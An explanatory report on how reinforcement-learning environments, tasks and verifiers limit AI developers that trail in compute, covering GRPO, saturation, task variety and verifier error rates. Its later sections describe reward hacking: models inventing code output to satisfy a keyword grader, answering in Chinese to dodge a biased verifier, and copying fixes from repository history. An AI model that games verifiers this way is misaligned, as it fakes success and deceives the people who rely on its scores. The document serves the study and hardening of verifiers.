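# Reinforcement-learning environments and verifiers as limits on AI developers that trail in compute

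## What are environments, tasks and verifiers, and what do they do in training?

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to favour whatever scored well. The model acts inside an *environment*, which is software such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. A *task* is one problem inside an environment, made up of an instruction and a way of scoring the result. The *verifier*, which some developers call a grader, does the scoring.

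RL follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of existing text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained its V4.1-Flash model on 45 trillion tokens, or fragments of text and images, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Much of that came from web pages, PDFs and public code that people had produced for other reasons. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that pretraining had the entire internet to draw on, but developers must construct most RL tasks from scratch. Even public code needs a lot of filtering before it yields usable tasks. SWE-rebench, a project they describe, started from 450,000 proposed code changes on the hosting site GitHub and ended with 21,336 tasks.

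OpenAI began the current wave of RL with its o1 model in September 2024. In a review of 2025, Willison (2025) found that nearly every other major developer had followed. The first tasks were math and coding problems, whose answers a program can check. Developers have since moved on to tasks involving expense reports, customer databases and slide decks.

### One training step

Fixing a bug is a good example because both the work and the check are easy to picture. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the full training procedure for an open model with 32 billion weights.

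Suppose a user reports that a program's calendar crashes on 29 February. The trainers take a copy of the program's code repository from before a human fixed the bug. They put it, with all the software it needs to run, into a container, which is a sealed-off virtual computer that can be reset for every attempt. The model's instruction is the text of the bug report. The model has a command line, a file editor and a command for submitting its repair, and it can read, edit and run code for at most 150 turns or 90 minutes. Song and colleagues block two commands that display the repository's history, because the history may contain the human's fix.

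A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, and the model makes several at the same bug. The rollouts differ because the model chooses each word partly at random, so one may patch the wrong function while another finds the faulty leap-year rule. In each training step, Song and colleagues ran four rollouts on each of 32 problems, for a total of 128.

The reward then depends on a set of tests. Some failed before the repair and must now pass, such as one that opens the calendar on 29 February. The others passed before and must still pass, so a repair that breaks something else gets no reward. A rollout that passes every test gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. But the model sometimes kept checking its work until it ran out of turns, and about 24% of these unfinished attempts had fixed the bug. Song and colleagues therefore began testing whatever the model had written by then, and gave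 half the reward if it passed.

It remains to turn rewards into a change of weights. A widely used rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO drops the second model and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Each rollout receives an *advantage*:

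$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. If 2 of the 8 rollouts in a group fix the bug, the mean reward is 0.25, which is also the *pass rate*, the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If only one rollout succeeded, its advantage would be +2.65, so training pushes the model harder towards rarer successes.

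The optimiser makes every word the model wrote in a successful rollout slightly more likely, and every word in a failed one slightly less likely, in proportion to the advantage and with a cap on the change. Because the score covers the whole rollout, the optimiser also reinforces the mistakes in a successful one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a task scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is largest when half the rollouts succeed and zero when they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from a bug that it always fixes or never fixes.

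Developers vary this method. Song and colleagues compare each rollout with the average of the *other* rollouts and skip the division, which in the example would give +0.86 and −0.29. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the concern that dividing inflates the advantages on questions the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The Chinese video company Kuaishou uses a form of PPO instead, according to its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). All these methods are public, so a follower can copy them from a paper, but it cannot copy 20,000 working containers that way.

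In SWE-Master, RL raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of 500 real bug reports, from 57.8% to 61.4%. Most of the improvement came before RL, when Song and colleagues took a model that solved fewer than 10% and trained it to imitate successful rollouts by two other models. Those rollouts also came from containers and had to pass tests, so environments matter even to a developer that does little RL. One founder told Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that trailing developers tend to prefer this kind of imitation because large-scale RL is hard to set up.

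### Environments and verifiers in use

According to Kourabi and Patel, code repositories are the environments in highest demand. Developers use them in large numbers. The phone maker Xiaomi, for example, lists 90,000 coding tasks in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

Copies of websites and office programs let a model practise clicking and typing without using the real ones. Barber and Denain give the example of an imitation Airbnb, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates. In an imitation Excel, it might have to build a table of revenue by region from raw data. One copy of a spreadsheet program can hold hundreds of tasks, whereas a code container often holds just one.

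Other environments have no screen and offer only tool interfaces. The model calls a function, say to look up a customer's order, and reads the reply. DeepSeek asked employees and outside partners to use its model in their daily work and send back records of what happened, if they were willing. It then built imitations of the business tools that appeared in those records, with the same input formats and restrictions. Builders also combine several programs in one environment. With a chat program, a browser and a code editor, for example, the model can receive a message halfway through a job requesting an extra feature.

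Unlike a dataset, all of these change with each action the model takes, a difference that *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) stresses. The model can therefore make a mistake, see what follows from it and learn to recover.

The simplest verifier compares the model's answer with a reference answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard rule, in which the reward is 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. For code, as in the calendar example, the verifier runs unit tests, which are small programs that each check one behaviour of a larger program.

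Much professional work has neither a single right answer nor a test suite, so developers use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often by an expert, with a language model as the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to calculate the reward. Each criterion has a weight, negative if it describes a fault, and the judge answers yes or no to each. The reward is the weight of the good criteria the response meets plus the weight of the faults it avoids, divided by the total weight, ignoring minus signs. For example, a rubric for a legal memo might give 5 points for citing the governing statute, 3 for stating the filing deadline and −2 for inventing a precedent. A memo that cites the statute, omits the deadline and invents nothing scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. That score goes into the advantage formula just as a 1 or a 0 would.

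*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medical and scientific questions. On the medical test HealthBench, models trained with its best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge that gave only an overall mark. Rubrics have since spread to production models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the reports only partly document the practice. Any verifier can have flaws, and a model that exploits one to score well without doing the task is *reward hacking*.

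### Who makes them

Developers make many environments themselves. DeepSeek turns its employees' coding sessions and popular public repositories into tasks, and OpenAI has been building an in-house team for this kind of data. Developers also buy environments from other companies. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 sellers, nearly all of them young firms with fewer than 20 employees and one to three main customers. There are also larger *data vendors*, companies that sell tasks, environments, rubrics or expert labour to AI developers. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to deal mainly in human-labelled data and now sell environments too. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, one of the young environment firms (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). China has a similar industry, which Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) places half a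 year to a year behind the American one.

Engineers can build the software, but defining good work takes knowledge of the field, so vendors hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to write tasks, expected solutions and rubrics. Recruiters have advertised a rate of $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Opinions differ on whether such experts are the scarce part. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) assumes they are. In its method, specialists grade a small sample of search queries and explain their grades, and their explanations are condensed into a rubric that a model can apply without them. A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed thought that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them.

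### Leaders, followers and the question

In this report, a *leader* is a developer at the capability frontier with the most compute, and a *follower* is a developer that trails it in compute, whatever its country. The *compute ratio* is the leader's computing power for AI development divided by the follower's. The *capability gap* is how far the follower's best model trails the leader's, measured either in test scores or in the months the follower takes to reach a score the leader has already reached. If chips were the only thing in short supply, the compute ratio would largely determine the capability gap, but training also needs environments, tasks and verifiers.

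Several people close to the work think that good tasks and environments are in short supply. Barber and Denain call creating them a key bottleneck. Kuaishou reports that a scarcity of reproducible environments, verifiable rewards and good rollouts limits its coding model more than model size does. DeepSeek credits "essentially all" of the gains from V4.1-Flash's post-training, the stage that includes RL, to better data and environments.

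These statements need some care, because Kuaishou and DeepSeek both trail in compute and each is describing a pipeline it has just put great effort into. DeepSeek was also comparing environments with new algorithms, not with more chips. Compute still matters, because DeepSeek's report shows coding scores still rising as it put more compute into RL, and the training needed millions of sandboxes (isolated environments such as containers) running at once.

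A developer's *task stock* is the usable environments, tasks and verifiers it has, counted by quality and variety as well as number. A leader with ten times a follower's compute and the same task stock can run ten times as many rollouts, but on the same bugs and spreadsheets. The dispute is over whether, if tasks rather than chips are the scarce input, that lead in compute still brings a proportionate lead in capability, or whether the follower stays closer than its chips alone would suggest. The leader may also have a larger task stock, since it can pay experts such as lawyers to help make tasks.

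## Can more compute be wasted for lack of good tasks?

A model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same score, but generating them still uses compute. Barber and Denain conclude that without diverse, high-quality tasks, a developer that adds compute to RL risks wasting much of it.

### Groups that teach nothing

Suppose a model passes a task with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts. The chance that all of them get the same score is

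$$(1-p)^G + p^G$$

The table gives the chance that the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts. With 64 rollouts and a pass rate of 2%, this chance is about 0.98 to the power of 64, or 27%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, it is about 94%. The chance stays the same if the success and failure rates are swapped, so a task the model passes 98% of the time wastes as many groups as one it passes 2% of the time.

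| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 640 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 53% |
| 2% or 98% | 85% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% or 70% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

More compute can solve part of this problem by letting a developer train on harder tasks, but these take many more rollouts. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a developer using groups of 64 needs about 1,000 rollouts on average to get one useful group, compared with fewer than 90 at a pass rate of 2%. A leader with ten times the compute could run groups of 640 and learn from the harder task about half the time. More compute achieves nothing on a task that is broken or beyond the model's ability, and very little on one the model has mastered.

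Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One success in 128 is a pass rate of about 0.8%, so what counts as too hard depends partly on how many rollouts a developer can run. A task with a pass rate of zero may also be impossible, unless a second person has solved it without help. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because those at 0% become learnable as the model improves. Once a task's pass rate reached about 70%, a developer might replace it with something harder.

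That last figure is surprisingly low. At a 70% pass rate, a group of eight attempts is uninformative only 6% of the time, and by Bay and Yearick's result the update is still about 92% of its maximum size, so the model can still learn plenty from the task. Dropping it makes sense if harder tasks are available, which favours developers with many tasks, since those with few have to keep using the old ones.

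*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows how tasks can stop being useful for training as a model improves. A model with 7 billion weights was trained to sort lists of numbers by reasoning, without running code. Longer lists are harder to sort. When the training lists were all short, the share of problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others eventually fell to zero, and learning stopped. When the lists came from a very wide range of lengths, learning continued, but only a small fraction of the problems were at a useful level. The share of useful problems stayed highest when a program raised the top level by one each time the model solved 90% of the problems at that level.

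Developers can adjust the difficulty of a sorting task but not of a bug in a code repository, so with bugs they mostly have to measure difficulty and discard unsuitable tasks. For *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 45,320 containers for coding tasks, ran another model on each task four times, and kept rollouts only from tasks that it solved once or twice. That left about 9,000 containers, or one in five. A count of environments can therefore overstate a developer's supply of usable tasks several times over, and the usable fraction changes with every new model.

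Some researchers try to make tasks that are too hard or too easy useful for training instead of replacing them. *CoScale-RL* (2026) collects more worked solutions to problems the model cannot solve, trains the model on them until it sometimes succeeds, and then applies RL. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) starts with problems the model already solves reliably, which are useless in current training, and looks for differences in quality among the correct answers. Methods like these would let developers train for longer on the same set of tasks.

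### Saturation on a fixed set of tasks

A model saturates on a set of tasks when further training on them brings almost no improvement. One example is ProRL-1.5B-v2, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. Its developers trained it for more than 20,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on about 136,000 problems in math, coding, logic, science and following instructions. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by only 0.49 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues trained the same starting model on 400 environments they had built by hand and gained 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours.

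This is the most direct evidence that compute can go to waste for lack of tasks. It does not show which property of the new tasks mattered, because they were of a different kind and also adjusted their difficulty. *Golden Goose* (2026) got past the same plateau with tasks made from internet text, which suggests that more than one kind of new task can work. It also found that stronger models saturate earlier and more severely. If this holds at the frontier, leaders exhaust a given set of tasks before followers do, but the stronger model in that test had only 4 billion weights.

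How performance approaches such a plateau is the subject of the largest public study of RL compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours and found that an S-shaped curve fitted their runs well:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the pass rate on held-out problems after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

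The curve shows roughly how much a lead in compute matters when both developers have the same model, tasks and method. With $B$ = 2, about the value Khatri and colleagues measured for their final recipe, a developer gets half the possible gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$. A leader with ten times the follower's compute is therefore far ahead if the follower has only reached $C_{\text{mid}}$, but once the follower reaches ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$, any extra compute the leader has adds less than 1% of the possible gain.

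But a leader can use its surplus compute for more than extra passes over the same problems. Khatri and colleagues found several changes that raised the ceiling, and some of these use more compute: longer answers, larger batches and a bigger model. The bigger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the smaller one's RL compute. Technical changes also helped. A better loss function raised the ceiling, and higher-precision arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Changes to how the optimiser averages and normalises the rewards mostly affected speed, as did a schedule that reduced the chips' idle time.

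It is less clear whether the choice of tasks changes the ceiling or only how fast training reaches it. When Khatri and colleagues first tested ignoring groups with identical scores and retiring every problem that reached a 90% pass rate, each change raised the ceiling. Yet when they removed one ingredient at a time from the finished recipe, most versions reached about the same ceiling, and they list the ordering and selection of problems among the choices that mainly affect speed. Calibrating task difficulty well may thus save compute without raising the ceiling much.

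More importantly, the equation assumes fixed training data, which for most of these runs meant about 52,000 math problems that the model worked through repeatedly. The result is compatible with the bottleneck claim, since it includes a ceiling that more compute alone does not raise. But Khatri and colleagues did not vary the number of tasks, so their result does not show how much adding tasks would raise that ceiling.

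A year later, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the S-shape is needed. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on 48,000 math problems and fitted both the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Then they nearly doubled the compute to see which prediction held. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range, but beyond it the math run stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling. A second run, with 5,000 coding problems added, bent as the S-curve predicts. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for math. A developer therefore cannot easily tell from the early part of a run whether a plateau is near. The result is also in some tension with the idea that variety postpones saturation, though two runs are weak evidence.

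Cheng and colleagues report that after RL, their models often solved more math problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, however, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. A problem that a model never solves in 1,024 attempts is no use for further RL, so training on one set of tasks can shrink or enlarge the set of other tasks from which the model can still learn.

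A flat curve also doesn't prove that the tasks are exhausted. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) constructs new models from the weight updates of a finished run, with no further RL. In tests on math and code, these models beat every checkpoint measured during the run. Tasks may sometimes look exhausted because the optimiser failed to find the best weights.

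### More environments, or more problems in each?

A single environment can generate unlimited problems, such as new lists to sort, but Zeng and colleagues found that models still benefited from training on a greater variety of environments. They compared training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each larger collection containing the smaller ones and everything else the same. All four models they tried did better with more environments when tested on 2,500 problems from 50 environments they had never seen.

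In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write environments, mostly logic and algorithm puzzles. They used these to train a model with 7 billion weights, varying the number of environments but keeping the total at about 16,000 problems. Before RL, the model scored 65.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task. After RL, it scored 71.2% with 25 environments, 69.9% with 100, and 75.2% with 400 environments of 40 problems each.

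The 400-environment version clearly performed best, but the version with 25 environments beat the one with 100. He and colleagues drew each smaller set at random, so chance may explain that reversal and could also account for part of the lead at 400. The experiment is evidence that variety helps, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much each additional environment helps.

He and colleagues also compared ways of scoring answers. The score on BIG-Bench Hard was 75.2% when a program checked the model's answers, and 68.8% when the language model worked out reference answers by reasoning, without running code. A third version, in which code computed the reference answers, scored 74.9%, so most of the advantage came from running code rather than from having a separate checking program. On a harder version of the benchmark, all three methods scored between 14.2% and 14.6%. Wrong reference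 answers are one likely reason for the difference on the easier benchmark. A task with an unreliable verifier can waste compute even if its difficulty suits the model.

*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) turned programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments and trained a model on 64 at a time. It replaced an environment when its difficulty had stopped rising, when the model kept failing completely, or when the model had stayed at the top difficulty level for several steps. Performance was still improving after more than 1,000 training steps, while models trained on fixed sets of math problems levelled off earlier. Increasing the number of environments from 8 to 64, 512 and then 2,739 brought steady but modest gains.

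The larger of Xu and colleagues' two models, with 4 billion weights, averaged 35.9% on five benchmarks before RL. It reached 52.0% after training on a fixed set of 7,500 math problems, 53.5% with the RLVE environments, and 54.3% with the new system. Most of the improvement came from doing RL at all. The differences between the training methods are also sensitive to tuning. With the smaller model, keeping stalled environments for ten steps instead of five cut the average from 40.2% to 38.1%, below the 39.1% from an ordinary set of 103,000 math problems.

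Fu and colleagues' coding containers are closer to commercial work, although they trained models to imitate successful rollouts rather than with RL. They trained models of 32 and 72 billion weights on rollouts from either their own containers or the older SWE-rebench collection. On SWE-bench Verified, the smaller model scored 50.2% when trained on SWE-rebench rollouts and 62.4% when trained on the new ones, while the larger model scored 63.4% and 66.0%. The larger model trained on the older tasks thus slightly outscored the smaller model trained on the better ones. Better tasks and a larger model each made up for much of the lack of the other, so they look more like inputs that can partly replace each other than like hard limits.

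The new collection also covered almost four times as many repositories and went through different quality checks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of environments. Fu and colleagues report that performance rose with no sign of saturation, but their curve plots performance against training steps, not the number of containers. It shows that the models were still learning from the containers they had.

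All of these experiments suggest that variety in tasks has some value. None used a frontier model, and most used puzzles or contest problems very different from the office work that developers now simulate. They make it plausible that a leader with too few kinds of task would waste compute, but they do not show that any leader has too few.

### The doubters' case

The argument about environments predates the current wave of RL. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo (2020) asked how hard it would be to find training environments that produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. His easy paths hypothesis holds that many environments would work, while his hard paths hypothesis holds that such environments are rare and most training leads to narrow skills. He took the hard paths hypothesis seriously because researchers had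 repeatedly trained programs on supposed hallmarks of intelligence, such as chess and Go, and each program became good only at the game it was trained on.

A commenter on the post replied that environments were not holding researchers back. Lack of a good simulator had never stopped anyone from solving Go, and researchers still could not get one program to master the dozens of Atari games they already had. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, had not completed one full pass through its training text. The commenter doubted that the field would ever have so many chips that its main problem was finding tasks hard enough to use them all.

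Ngo conceded that the claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the coming decades, and that GPT-3's breadth was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. But he asked whether researchers who suddenly had algorithms ten years ahead of their time and 10,000 times the compute would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI.

The commenter's argument was a good one for 2020. But a Go program that plays against copies of itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so its games never become too easy or too hard. Most work, such as preparing tax returns or resolving bug reports, has no equivalent. Some developers now describe roughly the situation the commenter found hard to imagine, though they say that good tasks are scarce, not that chips are plentiful.

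Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He expects better environments to drive a substantial part of progress, but he disputes the prediction that AI companies had so far trained on poor environments and would leap ahead once they got good ones. He thinks better environments had already contributed much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements were needed just to stay on the existing trend. Long-running trends consist of many such advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it.

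Greenblatt argues that even if companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, the trend would probably continue, because the extra effort would come out of other work that was nearly as productive. He allows an exception if companies had so far gained little from good environments and these turned out to be a much better investment than anything else, but he saw little public evidence of this. His argument is still compatible with a weaker version of the bottleneck claim, that if steady progress depends on a steady supply of better environments, a developer that cannot keep up the supply will fall behind, whatever its compute.

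Greenblatt also forecast in 2025 that, if the trend continued, in three years AI would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this kind of ability with a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

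Greenblatt's forecast implies that the time horizon will grow from one hour to a working month, or about 167 hours, by 2028. It would have to double roughly every five or six months to do so. At METR's current rate, it would grow from 27 hours to 167 in nine or ten months, about a year ahead of his forecast. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks along the way, but progress has clearly been faster than he expected.

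That counts against his forecast of steady progress, but not necessarily against his view of environments. Developers have also added compute and improved their algorithms since 2025, and a time horizon reflects all of these changes together. To attribute the acceleration to environments, one would need to know how well the same models would have performed if they had been trained with the same compute on the tasks available a year earlier.

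## What happens when a verifier is wrong?

A verifier can accept bad work (a *false accept*) or reject good work (a *false reject*). In the calendar example, a repair that prevents the crash in 2028 but not in later leap years might pass every test, while a correct repair might fail because the tests look for a function name that isn't in the bug report. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong rollouts that the verifier accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of correct rollouts that it rejects.

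Even a low false-accept rate matters on hard tasks, because most rollouts there are wrong. Suppose a share $p$ of rollouts are truly correct, and the verifier accepts all of these plus a share $a$ of the wrong ones. The share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong is then

$$\frac{(1-p)\,a}{p + (1-p)\,a}$$

If a verifier has a false-accept rate of 1%, meaning it accepts 1% of wrong rollouts, the share of rewards that go to wrong work depends on how hard the task is. When the true pass rate is 2%, the verifier accepts 200 correct rollouts and 98 wrong ones out of 10,000, so about a third of the rewards go to wrong work. When the true pass rate is 30%, it accepts 3,000 correct rollouts and 70 wrong ones, so only about 2% of the rewards do. To get down to 2% on the harder task, the verifier could accept only about one in 2,000 wrong rollouts, instead of one in 100. More compute lets a developer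 attempt harder tasks, but those tasks need stricter verifiers.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

The harm depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse random errors, where every wrong rollout has the same chance of being accepted. Their key quantity is

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

where $b$ is the false-reject rate. The model improves if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. GRPO divides $J$ by the standard deviation of the rewards to give the average difference in advantage between correct and wrong rollouts. In the example above, random false accepts reduce that difference by about 18% on the harder task and by less than 2% on the easier one. The model can therefore still learn when a third of its rewards are wrong, because those rewards are spread over many different mistakes.

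In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on simple Python problems and added random errors to the verifier's verdicts. They first reversed every verdict in randomly chosen groups of rollouts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the late-training score stayed within one percentage point of the 89% reached without errors. It stayed within about two points at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. Errors in individual rollouts did more damage, and a 10% error rate cut the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%.

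Some of the results are weaker than the title suggests. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted, without running the code, whether each test would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-weight model but only 70.4% with a 4-billion-weight model. These were single runs, and all three authors worked at Handshake, a data vendor that benefits if customers tolerate imperfect verifiers.

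A model can learn to trigger a verifier's errors if they follow a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted such errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026). When the verifier wrongly rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. False accepts were worse, because when the verifier accepted answers that were only close, it was accepting nearly every answer by about step 50. The rollouts in a group then all got the same score, and learning stalled.

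In another run, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model began writing code that it could not run and inventing the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. Egashira and colleagues found that the error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. Halving the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that it covered only one side of the true answer, lowered the initial error rate but worsened the final result.

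### Why reward hacking comes first

A model can hack a reward without intending to cheat. If it happens to produce a rollout that the verifier wrongly accepts, the optimiser makes similar rollouts more likely. The model may find the answer in the environment, meet the literal requirements of a test without doing the job, or fill a response with whatever a judge tends to credit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a simple case, in which some models copied solutions from a project's history. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings as a result.

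The practitioners Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. That ranking makes sense because a task that is too hard wastes compute, while training on a hackable task can also make the model worse even as the training score keeps rising.

Better models may also need better verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. They note that a model too weak to produce an exploit cannot learn it. A verifier that is good enough for a follower's model may therefore fail with a leader's, which would make the leader's progress depend more on new verifier work. For verifiers with reference answers, Gupta and Joshi treat this as a hypothesis.

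### How developers test a verifier

The first check is to run the verifier on a reference solution, which it should accept, and on the unrepaired starting point, which it should reject. This catches some serious faults. In an audit by Rajan that Gupta and Joshi cover, 61.9% of the replacement tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution. But a reference solution shows only that the verifier accepts one correct answer. A blind solve, in which a second person attempts the task without seeing the solution, can show whether the instructions are sufficient and whether the verifier accepts a different approach.

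The third check is to look for exploits repeatedly, because a single attempt can miss some. Rajan used an automated attacker to search for wrong repairs that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. Builders then fix the verifier and attack it again. Some of this work is cheap: an automated repair loop fixed 9 of 11 hackable tasks for $3.60. Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own rollouts at the start and end of training, because the model's behaviour changes in between.

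The environment needs checking too. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 imitation websites, including shops, banks and government services, with 6,842 tasks. Only 48.6% of the tasks had a workable solution path. The rest failed because of faults such as broken links or missing controls. Simple rule-based checks raised the share to 53.2%. Adding language-model reviewers and repairing the faults they found raised it to 94.8%, and took about 18 minutes per site.

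Zhang and colleagues then trained a model on the repaired sites, and it succeeded 58.7% of the time on sites it had not seen. Without the check that each task was achievable, the success rate fell to 38.5%. They report that training on the raw sites also worked poorly, because many failures came from the site rather than the model's choices. Raising the share of workable tasks from 48.6% to 94.8% nearly doubles the number of rollouts spent on workable tasks, as doubling the compute would. But the model had fewer than 10 million weights, so the effect on a large model could be quite different.

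### Faults that survived expert review

To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it.

One was faulty tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found substantial faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details missing from the instructions, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other faults.

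OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model struggled with them, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems it found mean that at least 16% of all 500 are faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had put the error rate at 5–10%.

The other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem statement for some tasks. A model that has memorized the fix can pass a test that a correct but different repair would fail, so training on such tasks may reward memorization more than skill.

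OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a broken task whose tests pass only if the code has a bug that makes the condition "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of".

Tests also accept bad work. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had project maintainers review fixes that passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. SWE-bench is a benchmark, but developers build training tasks from the same kind of project history, usually with less human review per task.

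### Which work is cheap to check?

| Domain | Usual check | Cost of checking | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Compare the final answer with a reference, or check a formal proof | Very low | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Code | Run tests in a container | Low once good tests exist | Tests miss bugs or demand unstated details |
| Office work | Inspect the changed records, or apply a rubric | Low for an invoice, high for a travel plan | Confirms that an action happened, not that it was right |
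| Law and medicine | A model applies an expert's rubric | Expert time per rubric, model time per answer | Credits partial or implied points |
| Research | Measure the result, or ask experts | Often high | The measurement covers only part of the goal |

Verifiers make errors even in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the math answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but that the checkers reject 7–14% of correct math answers and 42–65% of correct answers to general science questions. A formal proof checker can verify every step of a proof, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

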